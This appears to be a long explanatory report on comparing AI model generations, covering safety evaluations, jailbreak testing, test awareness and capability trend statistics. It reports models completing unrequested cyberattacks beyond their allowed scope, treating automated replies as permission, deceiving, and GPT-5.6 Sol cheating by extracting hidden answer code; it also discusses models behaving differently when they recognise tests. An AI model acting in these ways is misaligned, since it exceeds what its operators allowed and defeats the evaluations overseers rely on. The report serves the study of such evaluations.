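In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a cyberattack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI's summary on its own website also reports that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so these are not rates for the public product.

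Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and this test had no equivalent of the harmless twins. Astra is a much more skilled attacker than GPT-5.6 Sol. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that on a later AISI test, a simulated company network, Astra succeeded in every run it finished and Sol succeeded in none. Part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may therefore come from attacks that Sol would have attempted but failed to complete. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because AISI also found more unsanctioned activity of other kinds, including simple deception.

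The simulation may also have encouraged Astra in a way that real supervision would not. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, whereas a person could have refused. But when AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the work to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target outside that list.

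OpenAI reached the opposite overall conclusion, that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evidence included a simulation based on internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misconduct by Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, or about six per 10,000 tasks against 13. If the flags were independent events, Astra's rate would be between roughly 30% and 70% of Sol's, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

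Both results can be correct, because a model can behave better on average and worse in a few situations. There is a hint of this in OpenAI's own data, where Astra had fewer flags in total but more for searching for credentials. OpenAI simulated its own coding work, in which serious misconduct is rare, while AISI used what it knew of earlier incidents to look for a particular failure. OpenAI's average is the better guide to everyday work, and AISI's result is more relevant to whether Astra might do something drastic when left unsupervised.

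Rates from different tests are not comparable, even for one model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of serious flags in OpenAI's simulation was 0.13%, and the model completed an unrequested attack in 6.3% of AISI's runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported AISI's finding that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of cybersecurity tests, where cheating meant any prohibited or out-of-scope action that served the task's goal. Comparing Astra's 29.2% with 0.13% or 6.3%, rather than with 12.6%, would badly misstate the size of the change.

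### Changes in attitude to risk

Some differences between generations are hard to call safer or more dangerous. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. The models chose between a sure payoff and a gamble with even odds. They saw the choices first as bare numbers and then in 21 conditions, such as an investment decision or a choice about a model's own computing power.

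In six families, but not in GLM, the newer model chose the option with the higher average payoff more often than the older one did. The details of the situation shifted the choices of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 conditions, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11, GPT-4o in 10 and DeepSeek V3 in five, but shifted their successors' choices in at most one condition each. Most of the older models could calculate the average payoff, but they chose against it because of those details more often than the newer models did.

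A model that ignores irrelevant details is more predictable, so a test is a better guide to its later behaviour. But legal and moral constraints in the story also had little effect on several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether that makes them more dangerous depends on the work they do. Mikaelson and colleagues accept that choices between gambles may not predict what a model does as an agent.

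The researchers had to leave Claude Opus 5.5 out of the analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused one task on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure payoff came first. Opus 5 had refused none of its 17,750 calls. The refusals came from a safety filter that returned no reason. If the researchers had counted the refusals as cautious choices, Opus 5.5 would have appeared extremely averse to risk, although its choices on those questions are unknown. A strong safeguard can therefore leave a gap in the evidence about a model's underlying propensities.

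### Safeguards and the dispute over GPT-5

One way to compare safeguards is to measure how long it takes to defeat them. AISI's testers look for a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Time is a useful measure because a real attacker has to spend it too. But it also depends on the testers' skill, and they may have learned from the older model. If so, the 40-fold figure understates the improvement.

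Replaying old jailbreaks on a new model takes less work than developing new ones, but the result favours the new model because its developer has had the chance to fix those weaknesses. OpenAI used such replays to check that Astra had not become vulnerable again, and also ran new attacks. To compare generations, testers need to put equal effort into new attacks on both models.

A simpler test is to send harmful requests and count the harmful answers. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this with 120 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and claimed that GPT-5 was more harmful than GPT-4o. It judged 63 of GPT-5's 120 responses harmful, or 52.5%, and 52 of GPT-4o's, or 43.3%. The gap is 9.2 percentage points. For two independent samples of size n with harmful shares p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the gap is

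√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[(0.525 × 0.475 + 0.433 × 0.567)/120] ≈ 6.4 points

This gives a 95% interval of about −3 to +22 points. Most of that range would mean GPT-5 is worse, but the result is also compatible with no difference or a small improvement.

The two samples were not independent, however, because both models received the same prompts. The formula for paired tasks in the previous section is therefore more suitable, because it takes account of how far the two models' results rise and fall together:

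variance of the difference = variance of new + variance of old − 2 × covariance

In that formula, b is now the number of prompts on which only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer and c the number on which only GPT-4o did. The totals fix b − c at 11 but leave b and c themselves open:

| Only GPT-5 harmful (b) | Only GPT-4o harmful (c) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | +4 to +14 points |
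| 20 | 9 | +1 to +18 points |
| 36 | 25 | −3 to +22 points |

The last row is about what one would expect if the models' answers were unrelated, and it reproduces the unpaired interval. By this formula, the interval excludes zero if the models disagreed on 31 prompts or fewer. An exact test would be somewhat stricter. The same 63 and 52 can be good or weak evidence of a difference, depending on how many prompts the models disagreed on.

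In Li and colleagues' paired comparison on ODCV-Bench, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6-27B differ by 19 points, with an interval of 5 to 33. That interval excludes zero, so the test can distinguish the two models even though their separate 95% intervals, 49–76% for Grok and 30–58% for Qwen, overlap.

OpenAI replied that the campaign group had used the API, the interface through which other software calls a model, and not the ChatGPT app, which has additional safeguards. It also said it had since updated the version tested. The use of the API is a good objection to claims about what ChatGPT users would have seen. It is a weaker objection to the comparison, because if both models were reached through the API, GPT-4o would also have lacked the app's safeguards. The API's safeguards also matter because developers build products on it. The update means the result may no longer apply, but it doesn't show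 that the original comparison was wrong.

### When the newer model recognises the test

Better behaviour in a newer model may also mean that it is better at noticing tests. Let a be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, r its rate of misconduct in those runs, and u its rate in the others. Then

measured misconduct = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Suppose two models both misbehave in 20% of runs when they don't recognise a test and in 5% when they do. The older model recognises 10% of tests and the newer one 50%. The measured misconduct rate is 18.5% for the older model and 12.5% for the newer one, although they would behave identically in real use.

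The figures from Anthropic's audits, given in the first section, put a rough limit on this effect between neighbouring Claude models. The share of transcripts with strong signs that the model recognised the test rose by four percentage points from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and by eight from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2. Even if recognition prevented all misconduct, those increases would lower the measured rate by only about 6% and 12%, respectively. Reductions of that size could hide a small deterioration but could not produce a large improvement. Recognition alone could explain the halving of harm between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on V3AST-Bench only if Opus 4.8 recognised, and behaved well in, more than half of the cases that Opus 4.6 took for real.

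Testing can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. Feng and colleagues point out that a model that believes its performance is being tested may put finishing the task ahead of safety. In AISI's simulations, Astra might have attacked more readily because it saw that the targets weren't real, or less readily because it suspected a safety test. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results. Evaluators can reduce the problem by building tests from real work and removing obvious clues, as Feng and colleagues did with telltale names and hints. They can also compare each generation's results with and without such clues.

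### From the test to deployment

Li and colleagues designed ODCV-Bench to compare models on the same scenarios, and they rule out using it to estimate how often incidents happen in deployment. Nearly half of its scenarios are about healthcare and clinical trials, and real users have a different mix of work. The mix matters because misconduct rates can differ greatly even between scenarios with almost the same task. Models committed misconduct in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant application.

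V3AST-Bench also switched off the permission checks in Claude Code and Codex, and AISI switched off the filters on Astra for its simulations. Deployed models may have these protections, so the results can't show whether a newer model's protections make up for worse underlying behaviour.

Heavier use can also cancel out an improvement. If people gave Astra three times as much work as Sol, Astra would produce 102 serious flags to Sol's 73 at the rates found in OpenAI's simulation. Rare misconduct is especially hard to rule out in advance. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs of ODCV-Bench, but those runs covered only 40 scenarios, so the results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8.8% of scenarios. Records of real incidents can show some of the misconduct that such small samples miss.

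Evaluators also usually build matched tests around failures they have already seen, so a newer model that fails in a new way can do better than its predecessor on every existing test and still be more dangerous. AISI describes how to spot failures that no earlier model has shown as an urgent and open technical question.

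## Placing models that took different tests on one scale

If nobody can run the old model on the new test, statisticians can sometimes estimate its missing score from linking models, which took both tests. School examiners have long done something similar with people who sat two versions of an exam. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that the approach suits AI models well because they can often answer every question, which people rarely can.

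### The Rosetta Stone method

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this idea to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (published tests) on a single scale. They predict each score with one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. On a test with a steep slope, scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a short range of capability. Scores rise more gradually when the slope is shallow, usually because the tasks vary more in difficulty.

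The formula closely resembles item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exams. Item response theory uses the answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues use the average score on each test, since evaluators often publish nothing else.

Fitting the formula starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The data are 1,324 scores, which cover only 19% of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and test. To ensure that the tests overlapped enough, the researchers left out any model with scores on three or fewer tests.

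The scores alone don't determine the values of C, D and α. The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every C and D, or if we halve every C and D and double every α. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, and the remedy is to fix some of the values in advance. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, to match the public index that Epoch AI bases on this method.

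Because the zero point is arbitrary, the ratio of one model's capability to another's is meaningless. On the WinoGrande scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, but that does not mean GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable. The gaps between models can still be compared as ratios. GPT-4.5, at 2.09, is 0.56 units below GPT-5, a little over half the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### An example with one linking model

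Suppose an old model took only test A, a new model took only test B, and a third model took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both tests have a slope of 1 and let test A have a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | not taken |
| Linking | 88% | 27% |
| New | not taken | 50% |

Turning the formula round gives a model's capability from its score s:

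C = D + L(s), where L(s) = ln(s/(1 − s))

L(73%) is about 1, so the old model's capability is about 1. L(88%) is about 2, so the linking model's capability is about 2. The linking model scored 27% on test B, which means its capability is about 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is about 3. The new model scored 50% on test B, so its capability is also about 3, and the gap between the old and new models is about 2.

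The same numbers give an estimate of O₂, the score the old model would have got on test B, the new test. The old model has a capability of 1 and the test has a difficulty of 3, so the formula predicts 12%. The new model scored 50%, so the estimated gap is 38 percentage points.

The tests' difficulties cancel out of the comparison, leaving only the four scores:

gap = [L(new on B) − L(linking on B)] + [L(linking on A) − L(old on A)] = 1 + 1 = 2

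This method combines two like-for-like comparisons, so any error in the linking model's scores affects the result. If its true score on test A were 92% rather than 88%, its capability would be about 2.4, the difficulty of test B about 3.4 and the gap about 2.4. An error of four percentage points on the old test would therefore change the estimated gap by a fifth.

The error matters so much because the linking model scored near the top of test A. Each percentage point of score corresponds to 0.01/(α × s × (1 − s)) units of capability. With a slope of 1, that is 0.04 units at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 88% and 0.5 at 98%. Four-point errors are also easy to make. If test A has 200 questions, chance alone gives the linking model's score a 95% interval of about 83% to 93%. Faulty questions have a similar effect. If wrong answer keys cap every score on test A at 95%, the gap comes out at about 2.3.

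The direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. With the other three scores fixed, the new model stays ahead unless the linking model's true score on test A is below 50%. The old model's predicted score on test B changes only from 12% to 8%.

In a fit with many tests, a near-ceiling score is less of a problem if the same model also has mid-range scores on other tests. The mid-range scores largely determine the model's estimated capability, because near the ceiling even a large change in C hardly changes the predicted score. The problem is serious when near-ceiling scores are the only link between two groups of models.

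### Models with different strengths

A single number for each model can't show whether it is good at coding but bad at interpreting images. Ho and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a visual test, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

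These strengths can distort a comparison even between two models from the same developer. Suppose the old Claude model took only a visual test, the new one took only a coding test, and all the linking models came from other companies. The old model would look weaker than it is overall, and the new one stronger. If each error were 0.3 units, the gap between them would be 0.6 units too wide. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best available models gain about 0.55 units a year, so the choice of tests would add more than a year of apparent progress.

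Nevertheless, there is good evidence that one number captures much of what ordinary tests measure. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that models' estimated abilities correlate strongly across most of the tests developers use during early training. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 tests and compared how the tests ranked them. Rankings on reasoning tests often agreed with rankings on knowledge tests as closely as they agreed with rankings on other reasoning tests.

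## Judging a new model against the trend of earlier ones

Evaluators who have scored several generations of models on one scale can plot the scores against release dates. They fit a line to the earlier models' scores, extend it to the new model's release date, and treat any excess over the predicted score as a jump.

This method can support three claims about a new model: that it scores higher than its predecessor, that it scores higher than the trend predicted, and that it is the first of a series that improves faster than before. The first claim is enough to call the new model more capable than the old one. Because the trend rises, a model exactly on trend may still complete tasks twice as long as its predecessor could.

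Evaluators have also used trends to reassure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, the result was in line with the trend, and METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. METR also relied on its earlier finding that small steps beyond GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous. Being on trend is not reassuring in itself, because a long enough series of on-trend models would pass any fixed level of danger.

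If a measure of capability doubles every d months, the size of a jump after t months follows from three lines of arithmetic:

predicted value = starting value × 2^(t/d)

excess = observed value / predicted value

months ahead of trend = d × log₂(excess)

### AISI's time horizons for cyberattacks

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures time horizons on self-contained tasks such as breaking into a web application. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

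In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

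An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of trend. Suppose a new model arrives five months after the previous leader and has 2.5 times its horizon:

| Doubling time | Predicted growth in five months | Excess | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 5.6 |
| 4.7 months | 2.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 |

The model is above both trends, but its lead is almost half a year on one and about five weeks on the other.

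The example can't show whether the trend has steepened, even if the 4.7-month doubling time was correct until now. The new model could be a one-off jump, after which progress continues at the old rate, or the start of a faster trend. Growing 2.5 times in five months corresponds to a doubling time of 3.8 months. After another five months, a model would have 5.2 times the original horizon if the jump was a one-off and 6.3 times if the faster trend continued. Evaluators can rarely measure a single model precisely enough to tell those apart. The two predictions would differ by a factor of two only about 19 months after the new model.

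AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without this cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The cap also gives every generation the same budget, but results under it understate what well-funded attackers could do. They understate it most for the newest models, which gain more from extra tokens than earlier ones do, so the trend would probably be steeper at larger budgets.

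Even with the cap, the test was almost too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. These results are good evidence that both models were above the trend, but they barely limit how far above it the models could be.

The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each earlier model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check can't detect a problem with the tasks, since every model took the same ones. METR's data are more useful for that because they come from a different, broader set of software tasks. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from them, excluding Mythos Preview.

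In July 2026, AISI said the advances by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest it had seen in cyber capability since it began testing. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a rapid advance since April, after GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into the simulated company network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into.

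A single network that a model either solves or doesn't can't give a doubling time. The result also doesn't belong on the same chart as the horizons measured under a token cap, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. This is a weaker claim than saying that measurements show the faster pace has continued.

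### Anthropic's slope ratio

For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic built its own version of the capability index described in the previous section, using about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. It then took the Claude models that had each raised the company's best score and picked one as a breakpoint. It fitted one line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the index rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

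Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

The reason for such a wide range is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose five models came out in months 0, 12, 18, 21 and 24 and scored 100, 112, 119, 121 and 130. To keep the arithmetic simple, take each slope from the first and last models in its period:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope per month | Later slope per month | Ratio | Ratio if the newest model had scored 127 |
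|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Month 18 | 1.06 | 1.83 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Month 21 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With the latest breakpoint, the later slope depends on only two models, including the new one. A three-point error in the new model's score then changes the ratio from 3 to 2. With the earliest breakpoint, the same error matters much less, but a recent acceleration is harder to see because the later period includes older models.

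The newest model's score is often the least certain. Anthropic found that most of its tests were too easy to measure Mythos Preview well, and that only a few tests and models connected its internal results to the public ones. It considered the choice of tests its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the model's score. All three breakpoints gave a ratio well above 1, which is reasonable evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up but doesn't establish that it had doubled.

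The slope of a trend doesn't show what caused it to change. Anthropic was watching for AI that would compress two years of progress into one. It interviewed the staff involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, but it didn't publish the details outsiders would need to check this.

Later measurements have made a one-off step less likely. METR spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

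Unreleased models matter when deciding whether a new model marks a single step or a steeper trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

However, METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It also noted that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

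### Seven months ahead, or less than one

In 2026, analysts reached very different estimates of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. In May, *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public test results, put it less than one month ahead on cyber tests and one or two months ahead on general ones. In June, Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests into one index, using a method like the one in the previous section, and found the model about seven months ahead.

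| Analysis | Tests | Months ahead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cyber | 7 | 3 to 13 (90% interval) |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Cyber | 0.75 | 2.6 at the 90th percentile |
| *How good is Mythos?* | General, as in Epoch AI's public index | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | General, with a revised choice of tests | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |

Much of the disagreement about cyber skills comes from testing different versions of the model. The May analysis relied heavily on results from AISI and Microsoft, which had tested the weaker early checkpoint. When AISI tested the later checkpoint, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed a second, harder simulation three times, which no model had done before.

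The May analysis and Epoch AI's index also used different sets of tests. The strongest evidence in the May analysis against a large jump was CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the trend predicted. If CyberGym is saturated, as Epoch AI suspects, a large lead would not show in its scores. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which left more room for higher scores, came out too late for the May analysis. Much of the lead in Epoch AI's index came from those two tests, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-bench.

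The two analyses also combined their tests differently. The May analysis calculated a lead for each test and took the median, so an exceptional result on one or two tests had little influence. Epoch AI fitted a single index, which gave such results more weight. Both methods are defensible. The seven-month figure is best read as a lead in writing exploits, because that is what most of Epoch AI's tests measure. Epoch AI's estimate is the better supported of the two for that skill, in the version of the model that Anthropic gave to its partners.

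For general capabilities, the answer depends on whose trend is the baseline. In the May analysis, the lead was five to seven months on Anthropic's own index, which the company plotted only for Claude models, and 1.6 months after the scores were converted to Epoch AI's public scale, which covers all developers. Both figures can be right, because a company that had fallen behind its rivals could make an unusually large advance by its own standards and only a small one by the industry's. The industry trend is the better guide to whether the model gave attackers something new, while Anthropic's own trend is more useful for judging whether something had changed at the company.

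Inconsistent dating can also make a new model look further ahead of the trend than it is. The May analysis dated the other models from when the public could use them, but dated Mythos Preview from its announcement, because the public still couldn't use it. If developers usually have a model for two months before they release it, using the announcement date could by itself make Mythos Preview look two months ahead of the trend. The same problem affects any trend that mixes released and unreleased models.

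### When the measurements change

METR's time horizons are the best-known trend in AI capabilities, and METR has revised them several times. Its method predicts a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it is much shorter than the 50% horizon when β is small.

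In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. It also repaired or removed faulty tasks. It then estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models on its old list. Some of the others were no longer available. The changes didn't affect all models equally:

| Model | 50% horizon on the old tasks | 50% horizon on the new tasks | Change |
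|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The revision lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so the trend became steeper although no model had changed. It could also reverse a judgement about a single model. Opus 4.5 came out about three and a half months after GPT-5. On the old tasks its horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's, more than the 1.6 times predicted by the trend since 2023. On the new tasks it was 1.5 times GPT-5's, less than the 1.8 times predicted by the new trend.

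The starting date makes an even larger difference:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Many recent models will look far ahead of a trend that starts in 2019 but ordinary against one that starts in 2024. A late start is reasonable if something about AI development changed then, as AISI assumed when it started from the first reasoning models. It is much less convincing if the analyst chose the date after looking at the curve. A late start also leaves fewer models, so a single unusual one has more influence on the slope.

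In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that its software had mistakenly included a penalty that made every fitted curve too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which exaggerated the growth between them. Correcting the mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The same source gives a doubling time since 2023 of 129 days, based on METR's data in October 2026.

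Opus 4.6's corrected horizon still depended heavily on a few choices. METR calculated that if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine, even though it would have performed better. This is because unexpected failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can find online, the horizon fell to about seven hours, mostly because this removed five research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

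The required success rate can also determine whether a model looks unusual. Metavert lists a time horizon of 17.4 hours at 50% success for the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, from April 2026. That is 1.45 times the figure for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. With a doubling time of 129 days, a horizon would grow to about 1.4 times its length in two months, so the model was almost exactly on trend. At 80% success, its horizon was 3.1 hours, about 2.7 times the 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. The intervals around all these figures are wide, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

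GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to place, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
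| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A trend that starts from Opus 4.6 and doubles every 129 days would reach about 25 hours by June 2026. Sol was therefore either well below or far above the trend, depending on how cheating is scored. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this may understate Sol's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

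METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on OpenAI's results on other tests and partly on the long-term trend itself. That is a sensible way to decide without a good measurement, but METR's judgement isn't evidence that Sol followed the trend, because METR partly assumed that it did.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its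 staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

### What the intervals leave out

METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its groups of tasks, its individual tasks and the models' attempts. The intervals therefore include chance variation between attempts and at least part of the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. They often extend by a factor of two in each direction. They don't include uncertainty about the trend's starting date or the shape of the curve. A main author of the method wrote in a January clarification (METR, 2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

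An interval around a trend line is also narrower than the range in which a new model might fall. Individual models scatter around the line even when the line is exactly right. If s is the typical scatter, n the number of earlier models, tᵢ their release dates, t̄ the average of those dates and t the new model's date, then

standard error of the prediction = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

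The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's scatter around the line, and the other two terms account for uncertainty about the line itself. Suppose there are eight earlier models, released three months apart, which typically miss the line by half a doubling. For a model released three months after the last of them, the 95% range extends to 2.9 times the predicted horizon. Without the 1, it would extend to only 1.9 times. A model at 2.5 times the prediction is therefore within the range that ordinary scatter would produce, but it would look like a clear break to an analyst who considered only uncertainty about the line. *How good is Mythos?* acknowledges that its bands cover only that uncertainty. They are therefore too narrow for judging whether one model is exceptional.

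Doubling the length of tasks an AI can complete may be a bigger advance at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose with length among tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

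The leading models crossed this easy stretch between 2023, with GPT-4, and early 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was about an hour. Some of the rapid growth that METR measured in that period may reflect the scale more than the models. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 a year later, when the horizon doubled roughly every three to four months, depending on whether one includes the public tasks.

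People also make an error when they test a model against the trend because it already looked exceptional. If each new model has a 5% chance of exceeding the expected range by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 models does so is 64%. Someone who picks out that model and reports a 5% result has ignored the other 19. Anthropic tried to check for this by recalculating its index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. A better check is to wait for later models, since an analyst can't have chosen them for their results.

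Agreement between measurements also helps if they are independent. AISI and Epoch AI both found Mythos Preview above the trend in cyber skills, but Epoch AI's index includes AISI's tests, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be.

Even a precise trend may describe only tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data on work that OpenAI's models did inside the company. From June to October 2026, the length of task that the models could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied. Four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate, and research work at OpenAI differs from attacking a computer network. But the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model that handles tasks twice as long on a test can do twice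 as much in real use.

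## Human performance as the common yardstick

Evaluators can also use human performance to compare models that never took the same test. If similar groups of experts take the old and new tests, evaluators can compare each model's score with the experts' scores on its test. The experts then link the two tests, as a linking model would. METR's time horizons also use people as a reference, measuring tasks by how long they take skilled workers.

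There are two main designs. An expert baseline is the score that people get on the model's own test. An uplift trial compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model in a single experiment. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

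A ratio of 1 means the model gave no help, and a ratio of 2 means people did twice as well with it as without it.

### Expert baselines

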